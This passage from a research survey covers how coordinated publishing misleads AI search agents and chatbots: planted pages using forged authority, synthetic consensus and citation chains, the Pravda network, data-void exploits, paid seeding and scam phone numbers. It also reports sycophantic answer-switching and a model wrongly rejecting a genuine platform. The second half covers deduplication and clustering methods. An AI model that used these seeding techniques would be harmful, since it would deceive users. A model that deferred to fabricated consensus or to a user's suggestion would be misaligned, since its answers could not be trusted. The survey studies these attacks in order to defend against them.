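The models differed widely in how often they adopted a suggested answer. On a mix of questions they had first answered correctly or incorrectly, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time, while Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. Half of the suggestions were correct, so Opus 5 also rejected many correct answers. The models could reply only with a letter, and they read that several sources agreed without seeing what any of them had written. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a claim that sources agree, which an attacker can make in a single article.

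### Search agents that read manipulated pages

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested models that search the web. Their framework, SearchGEO, is named after *generative engine optimization*, the practice of writing pages so that AI systems include them in their answers. Thirteen models answered 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. A program between each agent and the search engine replaced some real results with invented pages promoting a product or service. The researchers measured the *attack success rate*, the share of attacked cases in which the agent recommended what the attacker wanted.

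They tried six versions of the attack on every question. Three versions hid text in a page or altered its search summary, and rarely worked. The other three gave false reasons to trust the recommendation. *Forged authority* used one page that looked like an institution's. *Synthetic consensus* used three pages that appeared to come from different kinds of sources and agreed without citing one another. A *citation chain* used an institutional page, a review that cited it, and a forum post that cited both.

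| Model | All six versions | Forged authority | Synthetic consensus | Citation chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 22.7% | 34.1% | 61.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 25.0% | 29.5% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 14.4% | 13.6% | 29.5% | 40.9% |
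| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 29.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2% | 9.1% | 2.3% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 6.4% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These rates apply only when the attacker's pages reach the search results, and in the main test the pages were at the very top. They do not show how easily a campaign on the open web could place pages there. The rates also understate the attacker's influence because they count only outright recommendations. In 15% of the citation-chain attacks that failed, the answer still moved markedly towards the attacker's claim.

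Chen and colleagues varied the number of planted pages from one to three on Gemini 3 Flash, the most vulnerable model. Repeating the same institutional page barely changed the success rate. Adding agreeing pages from apparently different sources raised it from 39% with one page to 55% with two and 77% with three. The position of the pages in the results made no significant difference.

By contrast, Schuster and colleagues found that repeating one source had almost as much effect as adding another. Their models were smaller and older and had to answer by choosing a letter, while Gemini 3 Flash wrote an answer from a list of search results. Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for new wording over exact copies is consistent with the SearchGEO result, and *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that models strongly discount exact repetitions. More capable models may therefore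 have learned to discount a text they have just read without learning to recognise the same claim in other words. The SearchGEO result is not enough to establish this, because it comes from one model and the additional pages differed in wording, apparent author and type of site at once.

The two models with the lowest rates reached them in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often identified the planted pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the remaining ones. GPT-5.4-mini searched little and seems to have relied mostly on what it already knew, which did not help when the question concerned something unfamiliar. In a further test, three planted pages recommended an invented add-on for an AI agent. GPT-5.4-mini recommended installing it in 17 of 18 cases and GPT-5.5 in 16, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly rejected the genuine agent platform OpenClaw,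 or a way of adding skills to it, in eight of ten related questions with no planted pages.

Chen and colleagues also tried a defensive prompt that asked agents to examine sources and check claims against one another. It reduced the success rate from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7. As in Schuster and colleagues' tests, the prompt reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

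### Models that reason before they answer

The best evidence that over-counting can disappear comes from Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the two models that Shao and colleagues ran with reasoning switched on. In some cases, the researchers replaced one report with either an exact copy or a paraphrase of an earlier one. Neither adds evidence, and for these two models their effects differed by at most 0.0006. The origins were labelled, however, so the models did not have to recognise the paraphrases themselves.

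An instruction against double counting can make models that already weigh evidence well less accurate. Shao and colleagues told the models to use only the earliest report from each source, which discarded good evidence when reports from one source were independent. In those cases, Opus and Sol followed the instruction, and their typical error in the stated probability rose from almost nothing to about 21 percentage points. The instruction also raised the typical error of Claude Haiku 5.5, run without reasoning, from about 12 points to 21. When the reports were fully dependent, it cut Haiku's error from about 18 points to 3.

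A gentler note said that copies add nothing but that other reports from the same source may add something. It did almost no harm to any of the four commercial models tested, but it also helped Haiku much less on fully dependent reports, reducing the error only from about 18 points to 17.

Labels can cause similar overcorrection when models judge news reports. Metales and colleagues added a note saying that three copies were reprints of one wire story. Llama 3.2 and phi4 hardly changed their answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran with its smallest reasoning budget because its reasoning cannot be switched off. It accepted 64% of the false claims after reading a single unlabelled report, but none after reading the three copies with the note. With the note, it also rejected every true claim about an invented person. Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have treated the note as a warning that the story was unreliable,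 since a model that treated the copies as one report should have accepted about as many claims as it did after reading one.

Recognising that sources share an origin is a separate skill from weighing them correctly. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) examines this in medicine, where several papers can come from one clinical trial. A later paper may report a new outcome from the same trial, and models that recognise the common trial can still count that paper as independent support.

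## Coordinated publishing aimed at AI systems

In the experiments on search agents and conflicting tables, researchers gave the model the planted text directly. On the open web, a publisher first has to get a page collected, ranked and read. Most research on whether publishers succeed at this concerns chatbots and AI search tools, which answer one person's question at a time, so it applies only indirectly to aggregating systems.

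### The Pravda network

The most discussed case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that translate and republish material from other pro-Kremlin sources. According to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council think tank's research group DFRLab, the network has used AI tools to publish millions of items. Its English-language site has been growing since 2023. Because the network republishes in bulk, one claim can appear on several sites and in several languages.

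In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of their answers. NewsGuard concluded that the network was "grooming" language models, which means publishing falsehoods in bulk so that they end up in training data or the search results that chatbots use.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, came to a different conclusion. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 from both Manchester and Bern. Because chatbots' answers vary, they asked each chatbot every question four times in each city, collecting 416 answers in total. They read each one and recorded whether it confirmed the false claim and whether it cited a Pravda site.

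Only 21 answers (5%) confirmed a false claim, and Gemini gave 14 of them. A Pravda site appeared in 34 answers (8%), nearly all from Copilot, and four of these used it to support the claim. Of the other 30, about two thirds warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to known disinformation. The rest presented Pravda as one side of conflicting reports. That may be harmless in a chatbot's answer, but a forecasting agent that mistakes a false report for one side of a real disagreement could change its probability estimate.

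Whether a chatbot cited Pravda depended heavily on the type of question:

| Type of question | Questions | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| Very specific claims found in Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 |
| Broad claims that major media had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |

Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced Pravda citations for all three types. Instead, the citations came from narrow questions, which they attribute to *data voids*, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches for such a topic uses whatever it finds. By their account, a user will rarely see the false claim, because the question has to be very specific, reliable coverage has to be thin, and the chatbot's safeguards have to fail. They warn that exaggerating the threat also does harm,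 since Kremlin campaigns overstate their influence to justify their budgets.

### Deliberate seeding or gaps in coverage

The 33% and 5% figures come from different chatbots, questions and rules for classifying answers, so the gap between them is hard to interpret. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts or its classification rules, and for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters. They also say it grouped answers that repeated a false claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. If so, the 33% is too high by an unknown amount.

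The study's own averages depend on the mix of questions too. Without the three broad questions, the share of answers citing Pravda would have been 10.6% instead of 8%. Thirteen questions is also a small number, even if each is asked many times, and the researchers describe the study as preliminary.

Neither study can show why a chatbot repeated a claim, because both tested only false claims that the network had published. Finding the reason would require a comparison with similar false claims that the network had not published.

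The argument from narrow questions works best against grooming through training data, which might change a model's answers on a whole subject. It is weaker against seeding aimed at search results. A page in a search index competes with other pages on the same topic, so even a very large campaign would succeed mostly where there is little competition, and both explanations would then predict citations on narrow questions. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids, but reply that Pravda would then concentrate on niche topics, whereas it republishes stories whether or not Western media have covered them. However, a network that republishes everything will fill some data voids without targeting them.

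The two explanations are compatible, because the network publishes the false page and the lack of reliable coverage gives it influence.

Bulk publishing and missing coverage call for different defences. Identifying a network and excluding its sites from search results and training data helps if bulk publishing is the main problem, but if the main problem is missing coverage, this may only promote the next poor source. Alyukov and colleagues instead suggest more support for good journalism, warnings on searches that lead into a data void, and cooperation between search engines and news organisations to fill gaps in advance. Those measures do little against someone who invents the topic, because news organisations can't cover a term before it exists.

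An aggregating system might need defences against both seeding and gaps in coverage. It would deal with seeding by checking whether its reports have a common operator. For gaps, it would count the unconnected sources that have covered the question and keep its forecast close to the starting probability when there are very few.

### Propaganda in training data

The network's pages have reached at least one collection that developers use for training. In April 2026 DFRLab published an audit of Common Crawl, a public archive that releases copies of around two billion web pages each month. The whole archive held 37 articles from Pravda's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab attributes the increase partly to the site's sitemap, a directory of its pages that makes them all easy for crawlers to collect.

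Forty thousand pages would make up only 0.002% of a single monthly release, but DFRLab expects them to skew models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, especially in languages with less training data. It could not test this. It gave a model the opening sentence of an article and checked whether the model continued it word for word. This method requires a large model without chatbot training. The one DFRLab used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, has no training data from after December 2023, and most of the Pravda articles were published later.

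The researchers tested older propaganda instead. The model reproduced almost all of a January 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT that made false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl archived the article at least 17 times that year. The model reproduced nothing from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Developers filter and deduplicate an archive before training on it, so a page in Common Crawl may never reach a model. A model that can recite an article from its first sentence also won't necessarily repeat the article's claims when asked about the subject.

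Coordinated content reaches a system that reads the news as it runs more directly through search results than through training data, and the operator can block a site from those results at any time. DFRLab argues that once a text has influenced a model's training, the only remedy is to retrain the model.

### Invented topics published on the open web

Researchers can determine whether published material causes an AI system's answers by publishing material themselves on a topic nobody has written about. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, did this with ten AI search tools, including ChatGPT, Perplexity, Google AI and the Chinese tools Doubao and DeepSeek.

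The researchers first recorded which sites each tool cited. The share of citations going to the twenty most-cited sites ranged from 20.5% for DeepSeek to 70.8% for Baidu's Wenxin. Many of these sites accept posts from the public. Of the 22 publishing platforms they tried, 15 had only low or medium barriers to opening an account and posting.

In April 2026 they posted articles about an invented concept on nine platforms that the tools often cited, including Medium, YouTube and the Chinese site Zhihu. They also posted articles about an invented product and articles that took a position on an existing topic. Each article contained *markers*, distinctive phrases or figures that would appear in an answer only if the tool had used the article. Eight of the ten tools cited the invented concept within seven days.

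| Topic | Tools that cited it | Later answers citing it | Later answers with a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion on an existing topic | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The percentages cover only tools that cited the topic, from the day each first did so. Across all ten tools and the whole week, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited one of the articles and 7.5% contained a marker. A citation doesn't mean that a tool used the content. Perplexity cited the invented concept in 37.1% of its later answers but never repeated a marker.

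The weaker results for the opinion are consistent with existing coverage crowding out planted articles. However, the three topics also differed in other ways, such as the kinds of question asked, and Liu and colleagues say they cannot isolate the cause. They repeated the test with ten more invented topics, with three posts each. Nine of the ten topics appeared in answers, and 28.8% of 2,100 answers contained a marker.

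Where an article appeared seemed to matter more than how many articles were published. The researchers wrote five matched pairs of articles about little-known places and put one of each pair on a site that the tools often cited and the other on a site they rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site always surfaced first. The most successful of the rarely cited sites needed 20 posts before any tool picked one up, and 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress blog received no citations within a week. On Sohu, an often-cited Chinese site, one post about an invented topic received 24 citations, and 20 posts about another received 128. Twenty times as many posts received roughly five times as many citations, though the comparison is rough because the topics differed. A single well-placed article may be enough, which would leave a system that merges repeated reports with nothing to merge.

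The researchers deleted all the articles on the eleventh day. Doubao still cited the invented concept on each of the next four days, presumably from stored copies.

They also bought the service from a vendor of generative engine optimization, the practice that Chen and colleagues imitated in SearchGEO. For $14, the vendor published 13 posts about a made-up research topic on five Chinese platforms within 28 minutes of payment. An hour after the last post, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its markers. This was a single purchase, so it shows that such a service can work but not how often. The posts came from established accounts that had covered unrelated businesses, which makes them harder to spot than posts from new accounts.

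In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) made up 56 false claims on which little or nothing existed online, published one page for each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The planted page appeared in 31% of 504 answers, usually as a cited source. Only 26.8% of the answers that cited or used a planted page contained any warning about it.

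Success depended mainly on which website hosted the page. Pages on a domain more than six years old appeared in 56% of answers. Pages on new domains appeared in 29% if the researchers had submitted them to Google by hand, and never if they had not. Neither the choice of model nor a sceptical tone in the question made a clear difference.

False claims attached to a recent news event were the most likely to succeed. Forecasting systems may be exposed to this because they often need information about events that have little reliable coverage yet. Most of the events in the test were minor, such as an air show. In the one case involving a heavily covered story, the Epstein files, the planted page appeared in one of nine answers.

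These experiments support parts of both explanations. Deliberate publishing caused the answers, since the topics did not exist beforehand, but the researchers had chosen topics with almost no competition. Guerra and colleagues also assumed that someone had already persuaded the user to ask about the planted term. An attacker trying to influence a forecasting agent would have to predict its searches.

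### False contact details

Fraudsters have exploited the same weakness to get people to call them. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (September 2026) described how ChatGPT, Gemini, Google AI and ordinary search engines were directing people to fake call centres that posed as banks, travel platforms and airlines, including Lufthansa. In a separate investigation reported by Gizmodo, the security company Aurascape found that scammers could get their phone numbers into answers from Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews.

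Gizmodo points out that con artists planted fake customer service numbers in Google's search results for years before chatbots existed, so some of the pages that now mislead AI tools may have been written for human searchers.

*AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a related test in which the company Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy products from about 151 brands. Risky sites, such as imitations of real shops, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed such a site, 57% recommended it and 9% warned against it. The problem was worst for smaller brands and for questions about a brand's regional websites. This fits the data-void explanation, but the test did not measure how much reliable information was available on each brand.

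A system can check a company's phone number against its website. An event that has just happened often has no comparable official record, so a forecasting system has to rely more on whether reports of it agree.

### Coordinated accounts on Moltbook

Agents also read what other agents write. On Moltbook, a social network launched in January 2026, only AI agents can post, though people set them up and run them. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) searched nine days of posts for agents that might share an operator. Of 27,270 agents, 3,734 (13.7%) showed at least one of four signs of coordination: duplicate text, activity at the same times, similar names, or replies to their own posts.

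Duplicate text means identical posts or comments under different names. In the largest case, the same command for creating a cryptocurrency token appeared 2,411 times under 136 names. One person could have run all 136 agents, but separate people who wanted the token could have produced the same pattern, because the command is identical whoever posts it. Across the site, 51.2% of comments were exact copies of templates.

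To find agents active at the same times, Zhang and colleagues divided the nine days into windows of ten minutes and calculated a score for pairs of agents:

score = windows in which both were active / windows in which at least one was active

Two agents called VoiceOfContext and FaithfulWitness were both active in 61 of 64 windows, a score of 0.95. The researchers found 160 pairs with scores above 0.5. A single operator would explain such overlap, but so would two owners who had set their agents to the same schedule.

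They also found 301 groups of names that shared a beginning and differed only in a number. The largest group had 141 names starting with "coalition_node_". Such names are fairly good evidence that the agents in a group had the same operator, but they don't show that the operator meant to deceive, since someone who wanted the agents to look independent probably wouldn't number them.

The weakest sign is that 1,183 agents replied to their own posts. An agent can do this without a partner, for example because its software fails to recognise its own text. If none of these agents showed another sign, almost a third of the 3,734 would be included on this sign alone.

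The evidence is stronger for the twenty agents that showed three or more signs. But an operator who varies the names, posting times and wording could avoid all four signs. The true number of coordinated agents could therefore be lower or higher than 3,734. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed more sophisticated coordination.

A system that extracts only the text of Moltbook posts can detect duplicate text but not the other signs of coordination, which require the account name and time of each post.

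### From chatbots to aggregating systems

None of these studies measured how coordinated content affects an aggregating system in everyday use. The chatbot studies count answers that cite a page or repeat a claim, but planted reports could move an aggregating system's forecast from 30% to 45% without any visible citation. A low rate of repeated claims in chatbots therefore doesn't show that forecasts are safe. Conversely, a planted page that a search tool cites in a third of its answers might barely move a forecast based on twenty other reports.

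They also did not measure what happens when several agents search at once. If only one of ten agents finds a planted page, the other nine may outvote it. The result therefore depends on how much the agents' searches overlap and whether any agent searches for the planted topic.

Campaigns with several pages also need more study. Guerra and colleagues used one page per claim, and they suggest studying campaigns across several pages, websites or platforms because these could make a claim appear corroborated. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) comes closer to this by testing research agents with invented documents that all support one false conclusion and contain the same false figures. Some are written like forum posts and others like scientific papers. But the test runs offline, so the documents don't have to get past a real search engine or compete with new reporting.

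It is also unknown how much of the material in ordinary news feeds is coordinated. An operator could estimate the effect of a known network such as Pravda by running the same questions with and without its pages and comparing the forecasts. That would measure the influence of sites already identified, but not of posts like the 13 that Liu and colleagues bought, which came from ordinary-looking accounts on widely used platforms.

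## Grouping reports by event with embeddings

A system that collects forty printings of the Dresden fire story has to work out from the texts that there was only one fire. Comparing every text with every other soon takes a lot of computation, because *n* reports form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The 150,000 articles that Event Registry processes in a day would form more than 11 billion pairs. Systems therefore start with fast methods that catch the obvious copies, then apply slower methods to the rest.

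### Exact copies

The first pass removes texts that are identical character for character. It computes a *hash* of each text, a short code that is always the same for identical texts, and drops any text whose hash it has already stored. This needs no similarity threshold and practically never merges two different reports.

How much exact deduplication removes depends on the collection. Schelpe (2026), in *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that exact copies made up 0.16% of a clean academic collection of 22.2 million passages, but 24% of a small collection built largely from successive versions of Wikipedia articles and scientific papers. Schelpe, whose company makes deduplication software, also says that fifteen retrieved passages often include only five different ones, partly because keyword search and embedding search can return the same passage.

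A single changed comma gives a text a new hash, so this pass misses any reprint that an editor has touched.

### Near-copies

To find edited reprints, software compares short runs of consecutive words, or *shingles*. Take the sentence "A fire has stopped work at a chip factory in Dresden" and the same sentence with "plant" in place of "factory". Each contains nine three-word shingles, and they share the six that leave out the changed word. Their *Jaccard similarity* is the number of shingles found in both texts divided by the number found in either:

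J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = 6 / 12 = 0.5

In a 500-word article, the same change would affect at most three of 498 shingles and leave the similarity at about 0.99.

MinHash estimates the Jaccard similarity of two texts from short signatures. *Wiki Dumps to Training Corpora* (2026) recommends it for large collections because exact comparison is slow. The software uses a function to give every shingle a random-looking number, then records the lowest number in each text. Every shingle in the two texts is equally likely to have the lowest number, so the two recorded numbers match with a probability equal to the texts' Jaccard similarity. The software repeats this with a hundred or so different functions, and the recorded numbers make up each text's signature. The share of these numbers that match between two texts is an estimate of their similarity.

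Comparing every pair of signatures would still take too long. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) uses a common shortcut. It divides each signature of 112 numbers into 14 bands of eight and compares two texts only if they agree on all eight numbers in at least one band. The probability that a pair with similarity J gets compared is

1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴

The chance that a pair of documents is selected for comparison is about 92% at a similarity of 0.8 and 21% at 0.6. The software then checks each selected pair against a threshold of 0.8, joins linked pairs into groups and keeps one document per group. It misses some true pairs, but a reprint that is one of forty can still join the group through a link to any of the others.

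*SimHash* is an alternative that gives each text a string of ones and zeros, with similar texts getting strings that differ in only a few places. It approximates cosine similarity instead of shingle overlap. *In Defense of MinHash Over SimHash* (2014) proved that MinHash is the better search method for data that record only which words or shingles a text contains, even for finding texts with high cosine similarity.

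Metales and colleagues used MinHash to measure copying in a sample of about 200,000 news articles, and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. The linked articles formed 12,243 groups, so keeping one from each would remove about 25,000 articles. The share of near-copies varies widely between countries or languages. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) removed 22.4% of an Armenian web collection as near-copies, but only 0.9% of a Russian one from the same crawler.

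*From Zero to Hero* also ran two MinHash programs that differed only in how they cut texts into shingles. They agreed on whether to keep or remove 99.2% of the documents in a sample, but the second program reproduced only 71.9% of the first one's clusters exactly. This difference hardly matters to someone who only wants a smaller collection, but it matters more to a system that treats cluster size as evidence.

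Shingles work poorly on damaged text. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) compared hashing with embeddings on 10 million articles from scanned newspaper front pages. The average number of appearances per reprinted article was 11.55 with hashing, 6.41 with embeddings and 6.3 in a sample labelled by hand, so hashing had probably merged many articles that were not copies. Text from web pages is less damaged, but shingles still cannot match two reporters' accounts of the same fire if they use different words.

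### What to embed

Embeddings can match such accounts, but the system's designer first has to choose which text to embed. A full article contains background that has little to do with the event, while a headline may leave out where it happened.

*Real-time News Story Identification* (Škvorc, Ivačič and colleagues, 2025) compared several setups on 6,400 Slovene articles that people had sorted into 4,028 stories. The table gives results for the best embedding model. The first score measures how well the clusters matched the human grouping, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect match. The second measures how accurately the system recognised stories covered by only one article.

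| Text embedded | Match with human grouping | Accuracy on single-article stories |
|---|---|---|
| Full article | 0.838 | 72.0% |
| Summary | 0.780 | 73.0% |
| Names of people, places and organisations | 0.678 | 76.2% |
| Full article and names | 0.791 | 76.8% |

Škvorc and colleagues found that full articles were best for grouping, while names helped most in identifying stories covered by only one article. They therefore suggest using names to set those stories aside and then clustering the remaining articles by their full text.

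Adding extracted facts can also improve grouping. Zhang, Zou and Aw (2025), in *Enhancing Event-centric News Cluster Summarization via Data Sharpening and Localization Insights*, started with each article's title and first three sentences, then added facts about the main event extracted by a language model, one kind at a time. On a test set of 635 articles in four languages, adding the people involved, the place and a description of the event raised the match with human grouping from 87.5 to 90.8 out of 100. Adding the date as well lowered it to 88.9, possibly because reports of the same event give its date in different ways or not at all.

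A date is more useful as a separate rule. Two fires at one factory a year apart can produce nearly identical articles, so systems usually compare only reports published within a *time window*. Škvorc and colleagues allow ten days for every story. *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* (Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues, 2026), a study of 4.57 million articles about American shares, varies the window by type of event. It allows up to 90 days for takeovers and lawsuits but only two for market commentary. The researchers set these limits by measuring how quickly later coverage of a story stopped resembling the first day's coverage.

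One approach groups articles about the same company, day and type of event if the embeddings of their titles and summaries have a cosine similarity of at least 0.80, then matches each group against the company's open stories. Even after duplicates were removed, 55% of the articles were follow-up coverage of a story already running. Removing duplicates alone would therefore have left most of the repetition, though a follow-up may also contain new facts.

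### From similar pairs to clusters

Similarity is measured between two reports, but a cluster can contain forty, so a clustering algorithm needs a rule for deciding whether a report belongs in a group. Suppose report A describes the Dresden fire, report B describes the fire and warns that carmakers could run out of chips, and report C says that a carmaker has cut production because of a chip shortage. If the similarity threshold is 0.85, A matches B (0.88) and B matches C (0.87), but A does not match C (0.70).

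*Agglomerative clustering* starts with each report in its own cluster and repeatedly joins the two closest clusters until no two are close enough to join. Here it joins A and B first. What happens to C depends on the *linkage*, the rule for measuring the similarity between two clusters.

| Linkage | Similarity of C to the cluster of A and B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single (the closest pair) | 0.87 | C joins |
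| Average (the mean of all pairs) | (0.87 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.785 | C stays out |
| Complete (the least similar pair) | 0.70 | C stays out |

Single linkage puts a factory fire and a carmaker's production cut into one cluster because B mentions both. This is called *chaining*, and in a large collection it can link dozens of reports. Average and complete linkage avoid it here, but they are sensitive to small differences in similarity. If B and C had a similarity of 0.89, B would have joined C, leaving A in its own cluster. And if all three reports were about the same fire, keeping C out would be a mistake.

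Chaining does little harm among reprints, because copies of one text also resemble each other. Metales and colleagues found 4,974 groups of three or more articles, only 5% of which contained a pair with a similarity below 0.6. In these groups, 98% of the articles were direct near-copies of the earliest one. *American Stories* (2023), which groups reprints in historical newspapers, uses single linkage and then cuts links that connect otherwise separate groups.

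*Density-based clustering* groups reports that lie close together, separated by regions with few reports. In *Large Language Model Enhanced Clustering for News Event Detection*, Tarekegn (2024) tested HDBSCAN, a widely used version, on about 15,000 news articles. The user doesn't have to set the number of clusters, and clusters can have irregular shapes. HDBSCAN labels reports in sparse regions as "noise", but in news these reports often describe real events that only one outlet covered. Of the 4,028 stories in the Slovene collection, 3,199 had a single article. Discarding noise would lose such stories, so a system should count each noise report as a separate event.

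Both methods need the whole collection at once, but a news monitor receives reports continuously. It can cluster each day's reports from scratch, as the Ukrainian monitoring system in *Online Density-Based Clustering for Real-Time Narrative Evolution Monitoring* (2026) did. A story that continues past midnight then starts a new cluster, unless a later step links the new cluster to the old one.

The alternative is *online assignment*, in which the system compares each new report with the *centroid* (the average of the members' embeddings) of every recent cluster. The report joins the closest cluster if the similarity passes the threshold and otherwise starts a new one. If the centroid moves with each new member, a cluster about the fire can drift towards the chip shortage. Kargarzadeh and colleagues prevent this by fixing a story's centroid when the story first appears.

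### Same topic and same event

Two events of the same kind are harder to tell apart than a chip shortage and a factory fire, whose reports use different words. Škvorc and colleagues give the example of a match in Paris and a match in Berlin, where the two articles could be almost the same apart from the names and the score. Two articles about one election, however, may have little wording in common. General-purpose embeddings reflect what a text is about overall, so they can place the two match reports closer together than the two election reports.

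Training can change which texts get similar embeddings. In *Hierarchical Level-Wise News Article Clustering via Multilingual Matryoshka Embeddings*, Hanley and Durumeric (2025) trained a model on pairs of articles that people had rated from "very similar", meaning the same event, to "very dissimilar". They trained it so that the first quarter of each embedding separates broad themes, the first half separates topics and the full embedding separates events. They also replaced the names in 10,000 articles and labelled each altered article as only "somewhat similar" to its original. This trained the model to treat the same story with different names as a different event.

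They then tested how often a pair about the same event scored higher than a pair about different events. The rate was 93% for the trained model and 80% for the model they started from.

An embedding model can also be trained to group texts by origin. *Deep Learning for Economists* (2024) describes a model for historical news that places articles close together only if they come from the same agency text, so reports of the same event from different agencies stay apart. For the Dresden fire, this model would group the forty reprints but leave out a local reporter's own account. This makes it better suited to preventing double counting, because the reporter's account is additional evidence. A system that groups by event puts the reprints and the reporter's account in one cluster, and then needs a way to determine how much weight to give that cluster.

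### Setting the threshold

The usual way to choose a threshold is to have people label pairs of reports as the same event or different events, and then try several values. *Precision* is the share of joined pairs that really belong together. *Recall* is the share of pairs that belong together which the threshold joins. Their balance is the *F1 score*:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

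The following invented example has 100 labelled pairs, of which 40 describe the same event.

| Threshold | Same-event pairs joined | Different-event pairs joined | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 38 | 22 | 63% | 95% | 0.76 |
| 0.85 | 34 | 6 | 85% | 85% | 0.85 |
| 0.90 | 24 | 1 | 96% | 60% | 0.74 |

Hanley and Durumeric choose the value with the highest F1, which would be 0.85 here. But F1 weights precision and recall equally, and an operator who worries more about losing a real event than about counting one twice would choose 0.90.

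The labelled pairs also need to resemble the real collection. In the example, 40% of the pairs match, but in a news feed hardly any do. The 6,400 Slovene articles form about 20.5 million pairs, nearly all of them from different stories. A threshold that wrongly joined one in a thousand of them would create about 20,000 false links. Time windows help because they rule out most pairs before the threshold applies.

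A similarity threshold does not carry over between systems that use different embedding models, because each model's similarity scores are distributed differently. A threshold of 0.80 may be strict for one model and lax for another.

### Doubtful pairs and representatives

Errors are most likely in pairs close to the threshold, and a language model can check those pairs. For each new summary, Lyu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *NTS-CoT*, retrieve the most similar existing summaries and ask a model whether each describes the same event as the new one. *LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (2026) compares whole clusters and passes a pair to a language model only if the similarity of their centroids exceeds 0.92.

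Checking clusters with a language model costs much less than checking individual articles. In *Using LLM for Improving Key Event Discovery*, Nakshatri, Liu and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5 to summarize each cluster and then identify which summaries matched. This step merged, for example, a cluster titled "Texas Abortion Ban" with one titled "Texas Abortion Law". The project covered 90,000 articles, and all its model calls together cost less than $5.

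For small collections, a language model can do all the grouping. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the headlines, dates and sources of news stories about AI companies, and the model grouped the stories into clusters and chose one to represent each. No model could process a day's worth of Event Registry articles this way. Pairwise checks can also bring back chaining, because if a report needs only one match to join a cluster, a single wrong match can connect two events.

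Once the clusters are final, the system usually keeps one report from each for the model to read. In the Slovene data, this was the article from the outlet with the largest audience. For reprints, the earliest article is a reasonable choice, because nearly all the others closely match it.

An aggregating system does not have to delete the remaining reports. *Counting Protests in News Articles* (2021) describes a database that links each near-copy to the protests already recorded for the original article, so the copy stays on file without adding to the count. An aggregating system can similarly keep a list of each cluster's members, which it will need if it later weighs clusters by their sources or looks for contradictions within them.

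### Measuring false merges and false splits

A *false merge* puts reports of different events into one cluster. A *false split* puts reports of one event into different clusters, so the system still counts that event more than once. An algorithm can make both errors and find the right number of clusters, so a correct total doesn't prove that the grouping is correct. Suppose there are four reports of the fire and two of a strike at the same factory. If the algorithm puts three fire reports in one cluster and the fourth in another with both strike reports, it has made one error of each kind but found two clusters for two events.

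Precision and recall, calculated over all pairs of reports, can show the grouping errors. The algorithm grouped six pairs together, and four of those belong together, so precision is 4/6, or 67%. Seven pairs should be together, so recall is 4/7, or 57%. False merges lower precision, and false splits lower recall.

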